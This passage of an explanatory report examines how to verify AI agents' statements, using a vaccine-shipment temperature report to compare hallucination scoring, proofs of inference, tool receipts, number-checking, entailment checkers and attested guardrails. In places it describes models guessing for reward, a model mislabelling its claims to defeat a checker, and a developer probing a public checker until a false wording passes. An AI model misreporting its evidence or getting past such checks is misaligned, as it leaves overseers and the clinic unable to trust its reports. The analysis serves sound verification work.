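and the model does better to decline. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would in an exam.

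The *Nature* version tested this in February 2026 with four leading models of the time, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. As a safeguard, each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table gives the results when no penalty was stated. The error rates are calculated from rounded published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

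| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, but each model also gave fewer right ones. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy score would therefore leave it out. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

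### Objections to this account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the emphasis on scoring. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, only continues patterns in text and can't detect when it lacks a factual basis. In their view, better scoring changes how often a model hallucinates but doesn't remove the cause. They tested an external checker that compares a model's claims with a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain when a claim fails the check. They report that this prevented all false answers, and conclude that only such external checks can eliminate hallucination.

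Their experiment supports using outside checks, but it doesn't show that only outside checks can work. Their claim that a model has no basis for deciding when to abstain fits poorly with a comparison in the *Nature* paper. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, so about 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right. If it did equally well on the questions it had answered before, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, which would mean it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

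The same comparison shows how accuracy scores can hide errors. An older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. It scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the narrower point that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers, a model's inability to recall a fact and its reward for answering anyway, but don't measure them separately. Comparing GPT-5-mini with o4-mini doesn't separate the two causes either, because the models differ in much more than how their developers rewarded them.

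Others consider hallucination unavoidable for a different reason. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. OpenAI's summary of its research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain. Both can be right, because a system that always abstains never hallucinates, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes. That paper also studies how many questions a system can still guarantee to answer. None of this prevents a correct temperature report, because comparing 288 numbers with two limits is an easy computation.

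### Measuring errors on supplied records

The SimpleQA error rates, 28% to 47% without the safeguard, don't apply to the vaccine report. SimpleQA tests whether a model can recall obscure facts without looking anything up, whereas the agent already has the readings. Basu's benchmark does include tool results, but he put the mistakes into 1,200 of its 1,800 scenarios himself, so it measures how well his system detects errors rather than how often models make them.

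The clinic needs an error rate for its own task, which it can measure by giving the agent temperature records with known answers. It should count errors on warm shipments separately from errors on good ones. If 5% of shipments exceed the range, an agent that always writes "stayed within range" is right 95% of the time but misses every warm shipment.

If the agent correctly reports 149 warm records in a row, the clinic can be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 2% of such records. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 in a row. The test records should resemble the real ones, since 50 high readings are easier to notice than one. The prompt and the layout of the data should also match, because a model may read a table better than a long list.

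The clinic's result applies only to the model it tested, and the broker could switch to another one the next day. If the clinic has recorded the tested model's commitment, it can use a proof of inference to check that the same model wrote each later report.

### The claim that proofs make AI accurate

Companies that sell these proofs sometimes promise more than the proofs can show. TechRadar's *Why AI needs zkML*, an opinion article by the chief technology officer of the cryptography company Polyhedra, asks "how do you know if the information generated from AI is accurate?" and answers with zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML), which includes proofs of inference. It then describes the benefit more cautiously, as ensuring that outputs "are produced as expected". Such a proof can show this, but it can't show that the information is accurate. If a model gives "stayed within range" a probability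 of 0.6 and outputs it, that output was produced as expected even if the statement is false.

The article is right that people can tamper with AI outputs, and a proof of inference does expose an edited reply or a substituted model. Preventing substitution can make reports more accurate on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the advertised model misstates 2% of records and a cheaper one misstates 10%. A broker that uses the cheaper model for 30% of its reports has an overall error rate of

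0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

Requiring proofs brings this back to 2%, but it can't lower the advertised model's error rate. If the broker had been using a better model than it advertised, requiring proofs would make the reports worse.

Proofs also help people trace a mistake to its source. If the clinic receives a false report with a valid proof, it knows that the model produced the error and that nobody edited the sentence. The clinic can then test the model on similar records instead of accusing the broker of changing the text.

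### Proofs about training data

Another idea is to prove which data a model learned from. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to tie a model's response to the model and to an authorised dataset. An authority signs a description of the dataset, and the model's owner commits to the weights. The owner then proves the connection without revealing the data or the weights. The proof is meant to give statistical evidence that the model couldn't have reached its present state without exposure to the dataset. It doesn't cover every step of training, which would take a great deal of computation for a large model.

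In one example, a doctor asks about the life expectancy of patients diagnosed with breast cancer at a particular hospital between 1985 and 2025. The hospital wants the answer to come from a model trained on its own approved records. Proving that it did could help the hospital comply with rules on medical data, and might also prevent some errors by excluding models trained on unreliable sources.

But the model's answer to the doctor can still be wrong, because it requires a calculation over many patients, and training doesn't store their records in a table that the model can look up. Namazi and colleagues certify that the dataset is authorised, but Kalai and colleagues prove that errors follow even under the stronger assumption that every training text is true. Showing that the model was exposed to approved data also doesn't by itself rule out that it learned from other data.

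Such a proof is even less relevant to the shipment. The logger recorded the 288 readings after the model's training ended, so they can't be in its training data. A model trained only on accurate shipping records could still overlook the 9.1 °C reading.

### An error budget for the shipment

A rough calculation shows how much a proof of inference might improve the clinic's reports. Suppose a report can go wrong in three ways, with these invented probabilities:

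- The logger's reading is misleading: 1%.
- The model misstates the readings: 2%.
- Someone substitutes the model or alters its output: 0.1%.

If the three are independent, the probability that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.999 ≈ 3.08%.

A perfect proof of inference removes the third and leaves 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%. In 10,000 shipments, the number of faulty reports falls from about 308 to 298. Other improvements would do more:

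| Change | Reports with a fault |
|---|---|
| None | 3.08% |
| Remove all tampering | 2.98% |
| Halve the misleading readings | 2.59% |
| Halve the model's misstatements | 2.09% |
| Remove all misstatements | 1.10% |

The calculation counts a report as faulty even if two faults cancel out, as when a model misstates a wrong reading and happens to give the true value. This makes little difference when fault rates are this low.

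Requiring a proof could even increase the total. The provider may have to switch to an integer version of its model, which slightly lowered accuracy in Solberg's tests described earlier. If the switch raised misstatements from 2% to 2.2%, the total without any tampering would be 3.18%, higher than before. An increase of only about 0.1 percentage points would cancel the benefit.

### When tampering is the main danger

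This result depends on the assumed tampering rate of 0.1%. If that rate were 20%, about 22.4% of reports would have a fault, and a perfect proof would reduce this to 2.98%. Removing tampering helps more than removing misstatements whenever tampering is more common, which here means a rate above 2%.

An average can also hide where tampering happens. A carrier has no reason to falsify a good report, but it may lose a lot of money if a clinic rejects a shipment. Suppose 5% of shipments exceed the range and carriers falsify the report on 2% of those. That gives the overall rate of 0.1%, but among the warm shipments, which the clinic most needs to catch, tampering is as common as misstatement. Even if carriers falsified half of the reports on warm shipments, the overall rate would be only 2.5%.

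Tampering can also spread quickly, while accidental errors usually don't. Suppose a smart contract pays the carrier whenever it receives a report that the shipment stayed in range. A carrier that discovers it can write the report itself will probably do so every time, and others may copy it. Last year's tampering rate is then a poor predictor of next year's. Requiring a proof stops the carrier from inventing the model's reply, but the contract must also specify the prompt and require the complete signed record.

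Proofs are most useful when the parties have agreed to accept whatever a model computes. An insurer and a carrier might agree that a named model will calculate a risk score from the last 100 signed shipping records, and that the score will set the premium. The contract defines the right score as the model's output, so no outside fact can contradict it. If the carrier suspects the insurer of raising the score, a proof of inference can settle the dispute, as long as both sides accept the input records.

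## Checking an AI's statements against signed records

An insurer and a carrier can agree to accept whatever score a model computes, but the clinic wants to know whether the readings were in range. Answering that takes only arithmetic, so the carrier can prove the answer without a model. The clinic needs other checks for statements that nobody has written as a formula.

### Proving the condition and leaving the model out

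If the clinic may see the readings, it doesn't need a proof. A short program checks the signatures and counter values, compares each reading with the two limits, and finds the 9.1 °C reading immediately.

If the carrier wants to keep the readings private, the logger commits to each reading and signs the commitment together with the reading's number, so the clinic can see that none of the 288 is missing. The carrier then proves two threshold statements for each reading, 576 in all. Gopalakrishna's proofs took 6.2 milliseconds each for numbers with 32 binary digits, so all 576 would take about 3.6 seconds on one virtual processor. Eight binary digits are enough for these temperatures, and his eight-digit proofs took 1.9 milliseconds each, which would cut the total to about 1.1 seconds.

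The carrier can't produce the proof for this shipment because of the 9.1 °C reading. Gopalakrishna made 2,000 random attempts to forge a proof with the simpler of his two systems, and none succeeded. He treats this only as a test of the software, since the security depends on the mathematics.

A missing proof doesn't show that a reading was too high, because the carrier's software might have failed. But if a box arrives without a valid proof, the clinic can refuse to accept it until it has seen the readings.

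Once the clinic has a valid proof, ordinary software can use a template to write the report, with sentences such as "The logger signed 288 readings, and all of them were between 2.0 and 8.0 °C". Someone reviews the wording once, and no model can later change it to "the vaccine stayed cold throughout".

This works only for conditions that someone has written as a formula. Gopalakrishna's counterexample is whether a message is appropriate for a client, which doesn't reduce to arithmetic. A clinic might also ask an agent to summarise a month of deliveries and point out anything odd, and the model would write sentences that nobody had prepared a formula to check.

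### Receipts for tool results

When a model does write the report, software can compare its statements with what its tools returned. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the model requests a tool call, and a separate program called the runtime carries it out. The runtime then writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and selected facts such as a sender's name. It adds an authentication tag made with a key that the model never receives. The model gets the output and the receipt's number, and must label each claim in its reply with the kind of evidence for it.

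Basu took the labels from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the sources of knowledge. They mark a claim as direct tool output, an inference, a comparison, something from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a statement without evidence. The checker compares direct output with the receipt. For a claim that a search found nothing, the receipt must show zero results. For an inference, the checker only confirms that the data behind it exist.

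Suppose the runtime fetches the 288 readings and records the highest, 9.1 °C, as a fact. If the agent writes that the highest reading was 7.1 °C and labels this as direct output, the checker finds the mismatch. If it writes "stayed in range throughout" and labels this as an inference, the claim could pass because the readings exist, and the clinic would see a false statement marked as an inference. The result also depends on which facts the person who connected the tool to NabaOS chose to extract. If that person chose only the average, the checker has no highest reading to compare with the agent's claim.

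The tag is a message authentication code, like those in TLS, so anyone who can check it can also forge it. This is acceptable for people who run their own agents and worry only about the model's mistakes. But if the broker runs the agent, the broker has the key and could write false receipts. The clinic would do better to check the logger's own signatures.

Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the tag, but the formula he prints for the tag leaves that number out. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change the number from 3 to 5, and the tag would still match. The checker could detect this by counting the results in the original output, because the tag covers the output's hash.

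### How well the receipts worked in tests

Basu's benchmark is in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of its 1,800 scenarios, 600 are correct and the rest contain inserted errors, 200 for each of six kinds:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Results found, but the agent claims there were none | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
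| An inference stated as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The checks added about 12 milliseconds to each reply (Basu promises less than 15) and raised false alarms on 4% of the correct scenarios. Another method, which asks a model the same question twice and flags any differences, detected only 45% of the errors, raised false alarms on 12% of the correct scenarios, and added a delay of three to five seconds.

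Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which doesn't fit the table. The six kinds of error were equally common, and their detection rates average 87.2%. His rates for the four languages average 90.8%, although they describe the same 1,200 errors. The two averages differ by about 43 errors, and the lower one is safer to rely on.

It is also surprising that the checker missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, since it only has to look for a receipt and find none. The software probably failed to recognise some of the claims in the text.

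Natural errors may be harder to detect than inserted ones. For example, Basu created a false claim of absence by replacing the whole reply with "no results found". Real agents can distort a result more subtly, and he acknowledges that receipts may miss a misleading paraphrase. He also simulated the tools.

The system also relies on the model to label its own claims. Claude models did this in about 92% of replies, GPT-4 in 88% and models with public weights in 85%. NabaOS treats an unlabelled reply as having no evidence, which is cautious but helps the reader little. A model that labelled every inference as direct output would defeat part of the check, though a wrong count would still conflict with the receipt.

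Some agents call tools on their own, where the runtime can't monitor them. In those cases, NabaOS opens the cited web pages itself and repeats any calculations, which takes 200 to 500 milliseconds. A page may have changed or may block the request, so this check can miss an invented source or raise doubts about a real one.

### Checking the numbers in a sentence

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a narrower method that checks only numbers. The model attaches the identifier of a database entry to each number. The program that displays the text looks up the entry and marks the number as verified if the two match. Despite its name, the method needs no cryptographic proof, although the database can sign its entries.

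The display program decides which numbers get the mark, so a model can't fake the mark by typing a tick. A number without an identifier stays unmarked, and a number that fails the comparison gets a warning.

Whoever sets up the system chooses how exact the match must be. In Solatorio's example, a World Bank database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. Under the strictest rule, this gets a warning. Rounding to one decimal place would allow 5.7%, and rounding to whole numbers would also allow 6%. For the vaccine, rounding to whole numbers would be dangerous, because a reading of 8.4 °C could appear as a verified "8 °C".

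A mark also applies only to the number, not to the sentence around it. If the database includes the permitted limits, the agent could write "The shipment stayed between 2 and 8 °C throughout" and attach the right identifiers to the 2 and the 8. Both numbers would get a mark even if the sentence were false. Solatorio warns that users may mistake the marks for a guarantee of the whole answer.

Solatorio leaves totals and ratios to future work, so the method can't yet check a claim like "287 of 288 readings". The method also depends on the model to attach the identifiers. Solatorio mentions that models did this reasonably often in early experiments, but gives no measured rate.

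### Judging whether a record supports a sentence

Statements that a temperature was "in range throughout" and "in range except once" can contain the same numbers, so a clinic must check their meaning to tell them apart. An entailment model classifies whether one text supports a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Here the first text would be the temperature record and the second would be the agent's sentence.

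Measuring how similar two texts are doesn't establish whether an AI's statement matches a signed record, because a true sentence and a false one may differ by a single word. In Basu's tests, a similarity check detected 52% of the errors and wrongly flagged 18% of the correct scenarios.

An entailment model can misread 288 numbers just as the agent did. The clinic can have ordinary software summarize the readings first, for example as "288 readings, one above 8 °C, highest 9.1 °C", so that the entailment model only has to compare two short texts. The entailment model should also be a different model from the one that wrote the report, since two copies of the same model may make the same mistake.

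*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a related tool, Loki, which splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence and judges whether each claim is true. Loki caught 81% of the false statements but passed only 61% of the true ones. The average is 71%, and random guessing would score 50%. Some of the errors may come from poor search results, so a checker given the complete record could do better, but the clinic would have to measure this on its own shipments.

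### Proving that a checker ran

Jin and colleagues mainly address a different problem, which is that a developer may advertise a safety check and then skip it without users being able to tell. In their system, the developer starts a public program, which includes the checker, inside an enclave and then loads its private agent. Every reply must pass through the checker, and the attestation covers the question and reply as well as the program.

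They tested this by altering the checker's code, the attestation or the reply 210 times, and verification detected every change. The enclave made the checkers and the agent 25 to 38% slower. An attestation took 98 milliseconds to make and 5 milliseconds to verify, while Loki took 20 seconds to check an answer. Renting a server with an enclave cost 19 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for one without.

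In these tests the language models ran on outside services. The attestation covered the program that called them, but the user still had to trust each service to run the right model. A proof of inference could show that the service did so. According to Infobae, Anthropic suggests using FlashProve, among other uses, to prove that a particular model carried out a security analysis.

However, such proofs don't show that the checker was right. *KNOX* (2026) describes a hardware-based system for enforcing rules on AI models. If a rule is computable, the system's attestation shows that an action passed the rule before the tool ran. If a model has to judge the action, the attestation shows which model judged it, what input it received and what it answered. The paper calls the answer's correctness "an empirical property" of the judge, so someone has to measure it. Jin and colleagues likewise warn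 against advertising their method as proof of safety.

Because the checker is public, a dishonest developer can also test different wordings of a false statement on it before publishing. Suppose each wording has an independent 10% chance of passing. After ten wordings, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The developer can then publish a wording that passed, with a genuine attestation.

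### What a checker lets through

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 statements, of which 30 are false. A checker catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, so it flags 27 false statements and about 49 true ones. About 924 statements pass, including three false ones, so the share of false statements falls from 3% to about 0.3%.

Proving that the checker ran stops the broker from skipping the check, but it doesn't remove those three false statements. If, without that proof, the broker would skip the check for a fifth of the statements, about six false ones would go unchecked. The checker would miss two or three of the other false ones, so the clinic would receive about eight false statements instead of three.

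A checker with Loki's error rates would miss about six false statements and wrongly flag 378 true ones. Of the 402 statements it flagged, only 24 (6%) would be false. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, 71% of the statements Loki flagged were false, because false statements were much more common there. A clinic that relied on the 71% figure would get far more false alarms than it expected.

### Which statements a record can settle

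How well any of these checks can work depends on the kind of statement.

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted value | "Reading 170 was 9.1 °C" | The signed reading with that number |
| Total | "287 of 288 readings were in range" | A recalculation from the complete record |
| Absence | "No reading was above 8 °C" | A complete record and the right search |
| Cause | "The box warmed because the driver left the doors open" | Evidence from outside the temperature record |
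| Prediction | "The vaccine will still be effective in June" | A test in June |

Checking a quoted value takes only one signed reading, so missing data elsewhere don't matter. But a single withheld reading can make a total or a claim of absence wrong, so the clinic must check the logger's counter. A search can also come back empty because the agent searched for the wrong thing, so the clinic has to check the search terms too. For example, if the agent looks for high readings under last week's trip number, the tool correctly returns nothing, and Basu's checker confirms the empty result.

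Claims about causes are harder to check. A signed record from a door sensor could show that the doors were open when the box warmed up, but the cooling unit might have failed at the same time. If the agent makes a prediction, the clinic can check whether it quoted the manufacturer's storage data correctly, but that wouldn't settle whether the vaccine will work in June.

Real sentences mix these kinds of claim. "One reading reached 9.1 °C because the driver opened the doors, so the vaccine will last until June" contains a value, a cause and a prediction. The checker has to split the sentence and show a result for each part, because otherwise a correct 9.1 could make the whole sentence look verified.

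### Statements that never get a verdict

For some statements, even a complete and accurate record never yields a verdict. Runtime verification has a formal concept for this, monitorability. A monitor answers "true" or "false" only when no continuation of the record could change the answer. A property is monitorable if

for every finite record u, there is a finite continuation v after which the verdict is "true" or "false".

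If the logger in the clinic's refrigerator runs indefinitely, the claim "Whenever the alarm sounds, someone eventually checks the refrigerator" isn't monitorable, because no finite record can settle it. An unanswered alarm doesn't prove the claim false, because someone may still come, and a check after one alarm doesn't prove it true, because the next alarm may go unanswered.

Adding a deadline makes the claim monitorable, which only requires that a verdict remain possible. "Someone checks within 30 minutes of every alarm" becomes false as soon as 30 minutes pass after an alarm without a check. It can't become true while the logger is still running, so a clinic whose staff always respond in time will keep getting the result "inconclusive".

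The shipment avoids this problem because the trip ends after 48 hours. The problem can return if an agent's report uses words such as "always" and "eventually", as in "this carrier always responds to alarms". The clinic can ask for a version with fixed dates, such as "the carrier responded to all 14 alarms in March within 30 minutes", and check it.

A longer record or a deadline doesn't help check claims about causes. If the sensors record the same data whether the doors or the cooling unit caused the warming, Ferrando's condition for an exact monitor fails no matter how long the sensors run.

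### Appealing to a jury

Some disputes need human judgement. In the carbon-credit design by Esposito and colleagues, a landowner who disagrees with the proved score from a provider's image classifier can appeal to a jury.

The jury has two groups. Voters get random images and risk a small deposit, while certifiers choose their images and risk a larger one. All jurors first commit to their votes and reveal them later, so they can't copy one another. A juror who refuses to reveal a vote loses the whole deposit. The weight of a vote is

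√s × (α√r + (1 − α)r),

where s is the deposit, r is the juror's reputation, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the organisers set in advance. With α = 0.5, a juror with a deposit of 100 and a reputation of 4 gets a weight of 10 × (1 + 2) = 30. Raising the deposit to 400 only doubles the weight to 60, which is meant to stop rich jurors from dominating.

But a rich juror could split the 400 among four accounts. If each account had a reputation of 4, their combined weight would be 120. The design also awards a reputation point to jurors who vote with the final verdict and takes one from those who don't. This encourages jurors to predict the majority, which may differ from judging the image correctly.

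The provider can help the jury by supplying a heat map that shows which parts of the photo influenced the score. Esposito and colleagues want a proof for the map too, because a provider could otherwise invent an explanation that supports its side. The proof shows that the map came from the committed classifier, but not that the classifier relied on the right parts of the photo.

These proofs were slow even for tiny networks. The two classifiers had 463 and 23,365 parameters, and proving one result took between 57 seconds and 32 minutes on a laptop. Combining the proofs for a heat map took more than two hours. The researchers trained the classifiers on artificial images and didn't aim for high accuracy. They built the proof system and the contract that checks the proofs but only designed the voting, so there is no evidence yet of how well a jury would do.

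A jury could help the clinic with disputes about wording, such as whether "a brief, minor rise" fairly describes one reading of 9.1 °C. But a jury that saw only the logger's record couldn't determine the temperature of the vials.

### The cost of blocking a statement

When a check fails, the software can block the statement or deliver it with a warning. Basu lets each user choose, and suggests blocking for an agent that trades on financial markets and warnings for a general assistant.

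Blocking flagged statements means somebody has to review them. In the example with 1,000 statements, the better checker flagged about 76. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes nearly 13 hours, or about 28 minutes per false statement found. With Loki's rates, the review takes 67 hours, or nearly three hours per false statement found.

Blocking flagged statements is worthwhile if the harm from false statements outweighs the harm from delaying true ones. With the better checker, a false statement has to do more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a delay, because the checker flags about 1.8 true statements for every false one. With Loki's rates, it has to do about 16 times as much. A clinic can keep a box in its own refrigerator while someone reads the record, so a delay does little harm, and giving patients spoiled vaccine is much worse. A delay can do more harm when an agent controls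 the cooling unit, because blocking a correct command could let the vaccine warm up.

Blocking a whole report because one statement was flagged is especially wasteful. If a report contains ten true statements and the checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 40% of such reports will have at least one false alarm. Blocking only the flagged sentence keeps the rest, but the remaining text can mislead. If the software removes "One reading was 9.1 °C" and leaves "287 readings were in range", a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

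An agent can also abstain when it is unsure. As in the *Nature* tests, this prevents some wrong answers but loses some right ones. If the agent tends to abstain when the record contains an unusual reading, the missing reports will mostly be for the shipments that most need attention, so the clinic should first inspect the boxes that have no report.
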